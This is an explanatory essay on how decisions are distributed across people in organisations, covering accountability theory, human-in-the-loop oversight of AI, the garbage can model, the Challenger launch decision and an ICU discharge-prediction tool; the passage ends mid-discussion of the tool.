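# Who decides in organisations: decisions made by networks of people and the accountability of individuals

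## What does it mean to say that one person decided?

Organisations make many of the decisions that matter most to people, such as whether to lend them money, treat their illness or send them to prison. An organisation usually records such a decision under one name, that of the officer, doctor or judge who signed it. Scholars of management, law, philosophy and computing have asked how accurately naming one person reflects how the decision was made. The question also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because a common safeguard is to have a person check an AI system's recommendations and make the final decision.

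A refused loan shows why it can be hard to say that one person decided. Suppose that a florist applies to her bank for 15,000 euros to buy a delivery van, and a week later receives a refusal signed by a loan officer. According to the bank's records, the officer decided. But other people had shaped the decision before he opened the file. The bank's directors had set a limit on how many bad loans they would accept in a year, and a risk committee had turned that limit into a rule against lending to anyone with a credit score under 600. Analysts at an outside supplier had chosen a set of past loans and built the scoring model from them. A clerk at a credit bureau had recorded a late payment, and whoever designed the application form had left no space to explain that the florist was in hospital when the payment fell due. The officer, whom the branch manager expected to clear thirty files a day,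 saw a score of 580 and signed the refusal.

### Decision, authority and influence

The standard definition of a decision in management research comes from *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976), a study of 25 decision processes. Mintzberg and his co-authors say that an organisation has made a decision once it has committed itself to a particular course of action, which in most cases means setting aside money, staff or other resources for it. The decision process runs from the first stimulus for action to the commitment itself. On this definition, the florist's application started a process that ended with the decision.

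It is hard to say when the commitment happened. It could have happened when the officer signed, or when the risk committee voted, since that vote settled the outcome for every applicant with a score of 580 before the florist had filled in a form. Mintzberg returned to the problem two decades later. *Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) called the relationship between commitment and action ambiguous, and proposed that researchers study "interwoven networks of issues" instead of continuing to trace single decisions.

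Formal authority, the recognised right to approve or refuse something under a law, a contract or an organisation's rules, is easier to locate. For the florist's loan, the officer holds it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes this right from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. An officer who always follows the score has formal authority but little real authority. The supplier's analysts have no right to approve or refuse loans, but a small change to their model would move thousands of applicants across the cut-off for approval.

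Influence is wider than either kind of authority because it covers any effect on the outcome, including unintended ones. The clerk at the credit bureau, for example, influenced the refusal without knowing that the florist wanted a van. An outcome's decision network consists of all the people, teams, rules and tools that shape it, whether or not they hold formal authority over it. Such a network has no natural boundary, since even the people who taught the analysts statistics had some influence, so anyone who draws one has to say how much influence is enough to be included.

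One way to sort the members is by whether each was pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have changed if that person had chosen differently and everyone else had acted the same. If the florist would have scored 610 without the late payment, the clerk was pivotal. The officer was pivotal only if the bank's rules let him lend below 600. Several people can be pivotal for the same outcome, or nobody can be, as when two separate rules would each have blocked the loan.

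### Accountability and responsibility

The terms so far describe how the refusal came about, while accountability concerns what happens afterwards. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

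The duty in Bovens's definition can be formal, as with an official before a court, or informal, as at a press conference. He chose the neutral word "consequences" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people although they cannot punish anyone, and because a forum may also reward. But some consequence has to be possible, or the actor is only supplying information. Publishing documents is therefore not enough for accountability, since no particular forum has to examine them. If the bank sends the florist a page of reasons that she has no way to question, it has only given her information, but it is accountable if she can take the page to an ombudsman who can question the bank.

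One actor may also face several forums. Bovens's example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption. She had to appear before both a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and bad publicity wrecked her public image and career. In the loan example, the officer answers to the branch manager, while the bank answers to the ombudsman and perhaps to a court. Bovens's actor can be an organisation or an individual, so accountability in his sense does not require that one person decided.

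Bovens notes in *Two Concepts of Accountability* that in everyday speech people also use "accountability" more loosely, to mean a virtue in officials and organisations. An officer may be accountable in this sense if he is conscientious and open, even though no forum ever examines his work. The relation between actor and forum is more useful for studying organisations because an observer can check whether it exists.

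Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, draw on the philosopher John Searle to describe accountability as a status that institutions confer, much like being a company director. Contributing a great deal to an outcome doesn't make someone accountable for it, just as knowing a great deal about a company doesn't make someone its director. The status does presuppose some capacities, including being able to justify one's conduct and face consequences. A bank can make its loan officer accountable by adding a line to his job description, but he will know no more about the scoring model than before.

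Responsibility here means deserving praise or blame for an outcome, whether or not anyone demands an explanation. Bovens observes that French, German, Dutch, Japanese and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility", which may be one reason people confuse the two. In the loan example, they can fall on different people. Suppose the clerk carelessly entered the late payment under the wrong customer's name. The clerk deserves some blame but may never hear about the mistake, and the officer, who may have done nothing wrong, has to defend the refusal. When many people each contributed a little, it can be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

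### Five conditions

To say without qualification that the officer decided is to run all these ideas together. The single-decision-maker assumption is the belief that a decision has one identifiable maker, who acts at one moment, knows the relevant facts, can change the outcome and can answer for it. It contains five separate conditions:

1. One person. An identifiable individual made the choice, as opposed to a committee, a chain of officials or a rule.
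2. One moment. The choice happened at a time that an observer could date; the matter was open before it and settled after it.
3. Enough knowledge. At that moment the person knew the facts that bore on the choice, or could have found them out in the time available.
4. Power to change the outcome. The person could have chosen otherwise, and the outcome would then have been different.
5. Answerability afterwards. Some forum can ask the person to explain the choice, judge the explanation and attach consequences to it.

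Ordinary decisions can meet every condition in the list. A shopkeeper who refuses a customer credit in her own shop knows the customer, nobody else has a say, and she will be the one in court if she has broken a law against discrimination. The loan officer formally meets the first condition, but he meets the second only if the committee's earlier vote left his choice open. He knows the score but not how the analysts arrived at it, and his power depends on whether the bank allows exceptions. The answerability condition may hold in full even if all the others fail, which is the combination that worries critics of the assumption.

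The conditions for knowledge and power resemble some proposed for people who oversee automated systems. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how European Union institutions handle personal data, sets out four conditions for effective oversight, taken from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The system must offer a means of intervening, and the operator must have the relevant information, the agency to override the system when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. The five conditions above don't include fitting intentions, because a malicious or lazy officer can still be the one person who decided. The EDPS includes them because it is asking whether oversight will be effective, which is a more demanding question than who made the choice.

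### People in, on and around the loop

The EDPS's conditions belong to a debate whose terms mostly use the word "loop". A human in the loop must review or approve an automated system's output before it takes effect. At the bank, this means no refusal letter goes out until the officer signs it. With a human on the loop, the letters go out automatically while the officer watches a screen and can stop one. If nobody looks at all, the human is out of the loop. The practical difference between the first two is that an officer who does nothing holds back every letter when in the loop but lets them all go out when on it.

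Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the same three terms to weapons. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under an operator who can override it, and with the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The report still counts a weapon with an operator on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is very limited. One machine may fit more than one category. The SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea began testing on its border with North Korea in 2010, could not fire without a human command at the time, though an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

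*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to three lines of work. In aviation, a person must prevent unintended harm by an automatic system. In work on autonomous weapons, a person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, a person's labels and corrections help to train a model. The loan officer could have all three roles. He is there to catch mistakes, he authorises the refusal, and if the bank records his disagreements with the score, the analysts can use them to adjust the model. Catching mistakes takes attention and expertise, while authorising takes a recognised right. A person can supply training data without having that right or answering for the result.

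The phrase "in the loop" is now used in discussions of ethics, but its earliest clear appearance in print, according to *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022), was in a 1958 report of the United States Naval Research Laboratory, where engineers were trying to make missile fire control precise and stable. They treated the operator as a component of the control system. Two of them had written in 1954 that the behaviour demanded of the man should, where practicable, be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". They also recognised a separate role for people in monitoring the machine for safety, but did not mean this by "in the loop". By the early 1990s, machine learning researchers were using the phrase for a person who trains an algorithm.

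The meanings have not settled since. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission used "in the loop" for the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and extended "on the loop" to intervention in its design. The group also popularised "human in command", for the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and economic effects, and to decide when and how to use it. A capability to intervene is weaker than a duty to approve, so an organisation's claim that it keeps a human in the loop is hard to assess without knowing whether the system waits for that person's approval.

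Human oversight is the broadest of these terms and covers all the arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop an automated system. Even here, writers differ over whether a person or an organisation exercises it. The EDPS's 2025 paper defines oversight as the work of an operator, with at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper says people can also exercise oversight before a system goes into use, but it concentrates on the period when an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. The EDPS's 2026 checklist puts more weight on the conditions around the operator. It calls for clearly defined oversight, proper documentation, training and technical safeguards, and for more formal and robust processes where the risk to people is high. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight for some systems.

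### The single case and the purpose of the system

None of these arrangements specifies which decision the person is overseeing. The loan officer handles the florist's case, while the risk committee sets the rule for every future applicant who scores below 600. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) name these two roles in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. A practical decision-maker reviews the algorithm's recommendation for an individual and makes the final choice. A strategic decision-maker sets the long-term goals and selects the algorithm.

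Their running example is a public employment service. An algorithm predicts each job seeker's chances of finding work and recommends, say, a training course, and a caseworker accepts or changes the recommendation. The practical decision-maker in this example is really many caseworkers, each perhaps covering one region. The strategic decision-maker, who might be a politician or a regulator, picks the algorithm A with the highest value of

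F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

where g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each weight w expresses how much that statistic matters.

In this formulation, neither role is in full control. If caseworkers may override the algorithm as they please, the minister who chose the weights has no control over the values that the service ends up realising. Caseworkers, in turn, need to know the weights. Without them, even a caseworker who could predict every job seeker's prospects perfectly might give every course to the people whom it would most readily help into work, when the policy was also meant to encourage a particular group to gain qualifications.

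The distinction matters for complaints too. The loan officer can tell the florist that her score fell short of 600, but not why the cutoff is 600, because he did not set it. The people who set it have never seen her file.

### Why organisations and laws want one name

Organisations often name one person as the decider even though they know that committees write the rules and analysts build the models. Often they are assigning responsibility rather than describing how the outcome arose. The officer will answer for this refusal, however it came about. Evidence that many people shaped an outcome does not by itself show that such an assignment is a mistake. The assignment has to be judged by what it achieves, and its defenders can point to several advantages.

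The most obvious advantage of having one person decide is speed. One person with formal authority can commit the bank this afternoon, while gathering the committee, the analysts and the credit bureau to discuss the florist's file would take weeks and cost more than the van. A single decision with a name and a date also gives the florist something to appeal against, and whoever hears the appeal has a definite question to answer, which is whether the officer applied the rules correctly. Lawmakers have applied the same idea to automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, points to EU rules for online platforms that bring in "appropriately qualified staff" after an algorithm may already have made the first decision about a piece of content.

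Deterrence is another reason, and Human Rights Watch based part of its case against autonomous weapons on it. If such a weapon killed civilians unlawfully, the blame might fall on the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot. The organisation argued that holding any of the first three liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody could punish a robot. As a result, the law would deter less, and victims would be denied justice. This argument assumes that people take more care over an act when they expect to answer for it, an assumption that needs its own evidence.

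A person harmed by a decision wants someone to explain what happened and put it right. The EDPS's 2025 paper holds that people affected by an automated decision should receive an explanation that lets them understand, review and challenge it. Naming a human as the decision-maker seems to promise such an explanation. A Verfassungsblog article questions whether that promise always holds, and whether the mere presence of a human implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

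These advantages do not all depend on the same conditions. The bank can decide quickly, and the florist can appeal the decision, even if the officer understood little and could change nothing. Deterrence requires the power condition, because an officer threatened with punishment for a refusal he could not have prevented has a reason to find another job but no way to lend more wisely. Giving the florist a proper answer requires the knowledge condition, and the officer knows hardly more than she does about why her score was 580.

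## How do large decisions come about in organisations?

Large decisions, such as whether to build a factory, launch a spacecraft or release an AI model, are rarer than routine ones like refusing a loan. They can take months or years and are usually attributed to a chief executive or a senior official. Since the 1940s researchers have studied such decisions through interviews, documents, observation and computer simulation. Much of this work suggests that the executive or official chooses among options that other people have already shaped, though some of it describes executives who made the decision themselves.

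### Premises supplied by others

The political scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He treated a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from premises, some about values (what the organisation should aim for) and others about facts. Anyone who supplies a premise has a part in the decision, even if they never meet the person who draws the conclusion. In the florist's case, the bank's directors supplied a value premise when they set a limit on bad loans, and the analysts supplied a factual one when they linked low scores to missed payments. Once the officer added that the florist had scored 580, only one conclusion was possible. Simon thought that almost no decision in an organisation is made by one person alone, even when one person has final responsibility for it.

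Simon thought organisations had to work this way because people can process only so much information. They can't examine every alternative and trace all its consequences, so they look until they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Joshi and Chakraborty's *AI in the Garbage Cans* summarises his view of managers' work as a search for ways to meet goals that the organisation's structure sets, with the structure also drawing their attention to wherever performance has fallen short. In this account, managers rarely choose which problem to work on.

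In 1960 Simon divided decision-making into intelligence (finding and diagnosing the problem), design (working out alternatives) and choice. Most later field research followed this sequence, according to *Opening up Decision Making*. A single person can make the choice at the last stage, but someone who does only that depends on whoever diagnosed the problem and worked out the alternatives.

### The garbage can model

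Simon's sequence starts with a problem. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, argued that a decision may start almost anywhere in some organisations, which they called "organized anarchies". These organisations have vague or inconsistent goals, their members don't understand very well how the organisation works, and people join and leave decisions as other demands on their time allow. The model drew heavily on seven studies of universities.

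In such an organisation, four things move through it more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice. Suppose a university department meets to appoint a new head. The meeting is an occasion for choice. One lecturer comes because she is angry about teaching loads, and another because he is free that afternoon. A third has wanted a computing course for years and sees the appointment as a way to get one, so he has brought a solution and is looking for a problem to attach it to. The occasion is the garbage can, into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have brought. What ends up in it depends partly on which other meetings are held that week.

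The authors turned this idea into a computer program. Each run lasts 20 periods and has 10 choices, 10 participants and 20 problems. One new choice and two new problems enter in each of the first ten periods. The program then applies the same rules in every period:

1. It attaches each active problem to one choice. Among the choices open to that problem, it picks the one that seems closest to being made.
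2. It gives each participant's energy for the period to one choice, again the closest to being made among those in which the participant may take part.
3. It multiplies that energy by 0.6, the "solution coefficient", which stands for how easily the organisation finds solutions.
4. It counts a choice as made once the energy spent on it so far at least equals the energy that its attached problems require.

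In symbols, a choice is made when

0.6 × E ≥ r × n

where E is all the energy that participants have given the choice so far, n is the number of problems now attached to it, and r is the energy that each problem requires. The authors set r at 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 for a light, moderate or heavy load. Participants supply 5.5 units in each period, which comes to 66 units over the whole run after the multiplication by 0.6. Under a heavy load the 20 problems also require 66 units, so the organisation could solve them all only if it wasted nothing.

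Because n can fall as well as rise, a choice can go through in three ways. In a decision by resolution, participants put in enough energy to solve the attached problems. In a decision by oversight, a new choice arrives while the problems are attached elsewhere, and participants make it quickly without considering any of them. In a decision by flight, the problems leave. Suppose that under a moderate load a choice has two problems, which together require 4.4 units, and participants have spent 3 after the multiplication. If both problems move to another choice, the requirement drops to zero and the first choice goes through with neither problem solved. In the department, members might argue for weeks about the new head because the quarrel over teaching loads keeps coming up, then appoint someone in ten minutes once a separate committee on teaching loads has opened.

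The simulation varied four features of the organisation: which problems could reach which choices, who could take part in each choice, how energy was spread among participants, and the load. Three settings for each feature gave 81 kinds of organisation, and each was run with four different orders of arrival, making 324 runs. On average, only one of the ten choices remained unmade at the end of a run, but 12.3 of the 20 problems remained unsolved. Only 40% of choices resolved any problem. Important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. In organisations with a hierarchy, among choices that arrived early, 86% of the important ones were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones.

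In one of the arrangements, every choice had its own single decision maker, and any problem could attach to any choice. The decision makers made nearly all their decisions and used little energy, but solved almost no problems. An organisation that wanted quick decisions, each with a named person responsible, might find this design attractive.

Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, called the simulation by far the most influential model of its type. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts criticised it severely in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001), arguing that the program doesn't represent the theory it is supposed to illustrate. Solutions appear in it only as the number 0.6, so nothing in a run corresponds to the lecturer with his computing course. Participants all follow the same rule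 and tend to move together from choice to choice, which is more orderly than the anarchy the theory describes. Cohen and colleagues had themselves reported that decision makers and problems tended to follow each other around.

The critique means that the 40% figure results from the program's rules and shouldn't be read as an estimate for real organisations. Pinfield raised a separate objection after comparing the model with actual cases in 1986. *Opening up Decision Making* reports that he found hierarchy and specialisation largely determined who took part, so participation was much less fluid than the model assumes. The original authors had claimed only that their theory would describe a portion of almost any organisation's activities.

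More recent fieldwork supports the idea that solutions can come before problems. Joshi and Chakraborty drew on 600 hours of observation and 67 formal interviews in three large banks between 2018 and 2020. Bank managers began with a business problem and looked for an efficient answer, while data scientists began with patterns in the data and treated them as solutions to problems the bank might turn out to have.

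### Following decisions through firms

Andrew Pettigrew's *The Politics of Organizational Decision-Making* (1973) follows an actual decision, a British firm's purchase of a computer. The board had the formal authority to choose the supplier, but most of what the directors heard from the firm's technical staff and from the manufacturers came through one manager. He favoured one supplier and filtered the information in its favour, and the board chose that supplier. In Simon's terms, the manager controlled the factual premises. The directors had the power to change the outcome by refusing, but they lacked the knowledge to use it and had no easy way of finding out what they were missing.

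Mintzberg and colleagues looked for a common structure in their 25 decision processes. They expanded Simon's three stages into seven routines, which run from recognising that a decision is needed, through diagnosis, search and design, to choice and authorisation. Outside events and internal politics repeatedly interrupt the process, and the people involved often have to go back a step. Because authorisation is a separate routine, the person who approves a proposal may first see it after others have diagnosed the problem and designed the solution.

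A weakness of such studies is that researchers often interview managers after the event. Charles Schwenk suggested in 1985 that managers remember decisions as more logical and sequential than they were, and that researchers encourage this by asking about stages. When a study finds an orderly sequence ending in a clear choice, that finding may therefore be partly a result of the interviews.

In *Top Decisions* (1986), David Hickson and colleagues at the University of Bradford examined many more cases, covering 150 decisions in 30 British organisations. They sorted the processes into three kinds. Sporadic processes were the most disrupted and came closest to the garbage can. Constricted processes were closer to Simon's orderly sequence. Fluid processes lay between them and dealt with matters that were unusual but not controversial. They also found that opposition from powerful people was a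 leading cause of delay. Their results make it hard to defend either Simon's sequence or the garbage can as a general description, since each fits only some decisions.

All these studies assume that there is a decision to trace. *Opening up Decision Making* challenged that assumption with examples. A company announces that it will build a factory, and a researcher finds the board minute that records the decision. But the company's owner and president may have decided six months earlier, when she visited the site. A story also circulated in Europe about a car manufacturer whose top managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Perhaps someone had, or perhaps one person made a clay model, an engineer worked out what it would require, and thousands of other small steps led to the new car. An executive at General Motors said that he often didn't know when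 the company had made a decision, because someone at a meeting would sum up a developing position and the others would nod.

Langley, Mintzberg and their co-authors concluded that a "decision" is sometimes something observers read into events afterwards. They thought researchers had missed this by studying purchases and acquisitions, which leave documents, in bureaucracies that require formal approval before anyone acts. Their examples don't all support the same conclusion, though. In the factory story one person did decide, and the minute merely has the wrong date. The car is the only example in which there may have been no decider.

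### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had failed to contain the hot gas inside. The decision to launch is unusually well documented because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned the participants in public and reconstructed the day before the launch hour by hour in its 1986 report.

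NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Contractors at the lowest level, including Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified their own parts in writing. Project managers at NASA's centres formed the second level. Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project for the Marshall centre in Alabama and reported to Stanley Reinartz. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, was at the third level, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, was at the top.

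On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the next morning would be exceptionally cold in Florida, with about 26°F (−3°C) forecast for the time of launch. They feared that cold O-rings would harden and seal too slowly, and the company arranged a telephone conference with NASA for that evening. Thirty-four people at three sites took part, according to *Theorizing disaster* by the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004).

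Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the company's recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and on that flight the engineers had seen the worst leakage of hot gas past a seal. NASA staff questioned the evidence. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had worked on the seals, said he couldn't quantify the danger. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C).

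Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy argued that their data did not change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said Thiokol's recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objections. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line.

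The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then decided the company's position among themselves. They reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that if it failed, a second ring would hold.

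Lund later testified that he had changed his mind because Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening the managers had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. At about 11 pm Kilminster returned to the call and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. According to the official chronology, the others told him it was not his concern.

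### What the senior officials did not know

The dispute went no further up the launch chain. Early that evening, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had suggested that Reinartz warn Aldrich of a possible delay. Reinartz testified that he himself decided not to. Around half an hour after the conference, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that the O-ring concern was a matter for his level, and that they had resolved it. At 5 am he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern but had then recommended launching. Lucas was outside the launch chain and did not tell Moore or Aldrich.

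Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. They also didn't know that seal damage in 1985 had led to a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy had waived for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that the people who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts.

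Moore was at the top of the chain, but his case did not meet all five conditions. The knowledge condition failed outright, and the condition that one person made the choice held only formally. Moore had the authority to decide, but four managers in Utah decided what Thiokol would recommend, and Reinartz decided who would hear about it. There was also no single moment of decision. The matter was settled partly in the caucus and partly when nobody answered Reinartz's question, after earlier waivers had made flying with damaged seals routine.

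Moore could have changed the outcome by stopping the launch, but he wasn't the only one who could. Hardy had said that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objections, so the company's managers could probably have stopped it by repeating their first recommendation. Reinartz was probably pivotal as well, because Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the limit, although after seven deaths Thomas had a strong motive to believe this. Answerability was the condition that held most fully, because the Commission made people at every level, including Thiokol's managers and engineers, explain themselves in public.

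The Commission blamed Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally, and Thiokol's managers for reversing themselves to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan began her research expecting to find similar misconduct. She used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and concluded that the launch was a mistake made by people who were following the rules. For example, waiving a launch constraint looked to the Commission like ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review.

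Vaughan found that engineers and managers had reached their earlier judgements about the O-rings together. They would find damage after a flight, analyse it and classify it as an acceptable risk, and the next successful flight became a precedent for accepting more. She called this the "normalization of deviance". The reviews also condensed information on its way up. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts, but the top review got two pages and ten minutes. Senior officials could hear about O-ring damage without learning how serious it was, even if nobody hid anything from them. Vaughan called this "structural secrecy".

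She also found a bias in how the Commission chose its witnesses. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the conference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. This made the conference look more like a contest between engineers and managers than it was.

Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Her evidence explains why launching seemed reasonable to many of the people on the call, but it doesn't rule out that some of them could have acted differently. Lovingood worked in the same office as Reinartz, under the same rules and pressures, and he advised telling Aldrich. Reinartz could have followed that advice without knowing any more about O-rings than he did.

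### Evidence that executives do decide

The best field evidence for individual choice comes from much smaller organisations. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examines eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when the industry's technology and competition were changing very quickly. The researchers interviewed each chief executive and all of his immediate subordinates, and traced one or two major decisions at every firm. Executives at the same firm usually agreed about when a decision had begun and ended and how they had made it, so the decisions were not hard to locate. But the researchers chose from decisions that the chief executives had named, so they could not have included a case like the car that nobody decided to make.

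Four of the firms made their decisions in four months or less, while the other four took between six and eighteen months. Eisenhardt found that the fast firms considered more alternatives at once and used more up-to-date information about their own operations. Their chief executives took advice from the whole team and relied especially on one or two experienced colleagues. These findings supported her doubts about earlier researchers' claim that executives decide faster when they consult fewer people and look at fewer options.

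The fast firms also settled arguments in the same way, which one vice president called "consensus with qualification". Everyone discussed the question and tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive chose, often with the vice president responsible for that area. The chief executive of a firm that Eisenhardt calls Forefront said that "the functional heads do the talking" and "I pull the trigger." Some executives there wanted a new product to answer a competitor, others thought it would take engineers away from a better one, and others wanted to extend an existing product. After several meetings the chief executive chose, though not all the vice presidents agreed.

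Concentrating power in one person was not enough to make a firm decide quickly. The chief executive of Alpha, one of the slow firms, spent most of a year working alone on a single product idea, which his team rejected as soon as he presented it. With the annual meeting approaching, he chose another idea without consulting anyone. A firm called Presidential instead waited for everyone to agree. It took eighteen months to reach a decision, and did so only after several opponents had left. Eisenhardt found that the fast firms also performed better, though she describes the evidence for this as tenuous. The study covered only eight firms in one unusual industry.

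Other research measures how much a chief executive affects a company's results. One of Eisenhardt's slow firms, Omicron, replaced its chief executive, and in the new one's first year sales rose by 50% and the firm became profitable. But firms tend to replace their leaders when things are going badly, and some of these firms would have recovered anyway. In *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (1972), Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor tried to separate the leader's influence from others, using 20 years of data on 167 large American companies. They found that industry and company accounted for more of the variation in sales and earnings than the leader did, though leaders mattered more for profit margins.

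Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish hospital records for a better test in *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020). Chief executives who fall ill are away from the firm for a while, usually for reasons unrelated to its performance. These absences significantly affected profitability and investment, while the hospitalisation of other senior executives did not have similar effects. This is good evidence that chief executives are more than figureheads.

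Even if chief executives affect results, it doesn't follow that they make the decisions that carry their names. They may affect results through the people they hire and the targets they set, which supply premises for other people's decisions. They may also have the idea that everyone else then works on. *Opening up Decision Making* questions whether decisions can be located, but it also criticises researchers for leaving out individual insight, and gives the example of Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera. In 1943 his three-year-old daughter asked why she couldn't see the photograph he had just taken of her. By his own account, he worked out the camera, the film and the chemistry within an hour. Many people made the later decisions that turned his idea into a company, but they wouldn't have faced those decisions without it.

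### When one person decides

One person is most clearly the decider when the others have accepted in advance that this person will choose if they can't agree. Forefront's vice presidents knew this before they began to argue, so their disagreement had a definite end, and the choice stayed open until the chief executive made it. The factory owner in the story of the board minute was in a similar position, since her board may only have recorded a decision she had already made. Both chose before the organisation had committed itself, whereas the loan officer signs after the risk committee has voted.

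The person also needs information from more than one source. When a new chief executive took over Triumph, another of the fast firms, he spent about two weeks talking to people throughout the company before its executives settled on a strategy. The firm also held regular meetings at which junior staff reported directly to senior executives. One manager had controlled what Pettigrew's board heard, but no single manager could easily have done the same to Triumph's chief executive. Moore and Aldrich, by contrast, depended on Reinartz to tell them what Thiokol's engineers thought.

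Both conditions are easier to meet in a small firm. The microcomputer firms had 50 to 500 employees, and their top managers could meet in one room every week. The shuttle had 60,000 components, according to Vaughan, and more than 700 were in the same risk category as the booster seals. Moore could have spent two weeks asking engineers about any one of those components, but not about all of them before every launch.

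## What happens when an AI tool is built for one decision maker in a hospital?

Two researchers who watched the introduction of an AI tool in an intensive care unit (ICU) concluded that its designers were wrong to assume that a single well-informed person decides there. The assumption was plausible, because an ICU has more in common with the small computer firms in Eisenhardt's study than with the shuttle programme. Its doctors and nurses meet every morning, they can walk over to the patient they are discussing, and one senior doctor has the final say on which patients leave.

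*The anatomy of clinical decision-making* (Becker and Hoyer, 2024) reports on 27 months of ethnographic observation of everyday work in the ICU of a large academic hospital. The hospital was introducing a tool to support decisions about discharging patients, usually to an ordinary ward. According to Becker and Hoyer, the tool was designed for one intensive care doctor making each decision at a single moment. They instead observed a drawn-out process involving several people at different times and places. They suggest this mismatch is a neglected reason why AI tools have improved organisations' decisions less than their makers promised.

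### What a discharge tool predicts

A mistake in either direction can harm someone. Patients who leave the ICU too early may have to come back, and those who do tend to stay longer and die more often. Patients who leave too late occupy beds that sicker people may need. Pacmed Critical, a Dutch tool for the same decision, is not necessarily the one that Becker and Hoyer studied, but it shows what such a tool can offer. It uses machine learning on patients' electronic health records to estimate

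p = P(return to the ICU or death within 7 days | discharge now, patient's data)

where the vertical bar means "given". If p is 0.1, the model puts the chance that the patient will return or die within a week of leaving at one in ten.

Even when a tool predicts a patient's risk, someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable for discharge. *Intensive Care Unit Physicians' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* (van der Meijden, de Hond and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 64 doctors in Leiden and Amsterdam, conducted before their ICUs began using Pacmed Critical. In Leiden, the median doctor would discharge a patient whose predicted risk was 20% or lower and postpone the discharge at 40% or higher. In Amsterdam, where two intensivists had helped to develop the tool, the median thresholds were 10% and 20%. Doctors in Leiden would therefore typically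 discharge a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, while doctors in Amsterdam would typically keep that patient in the ICU.

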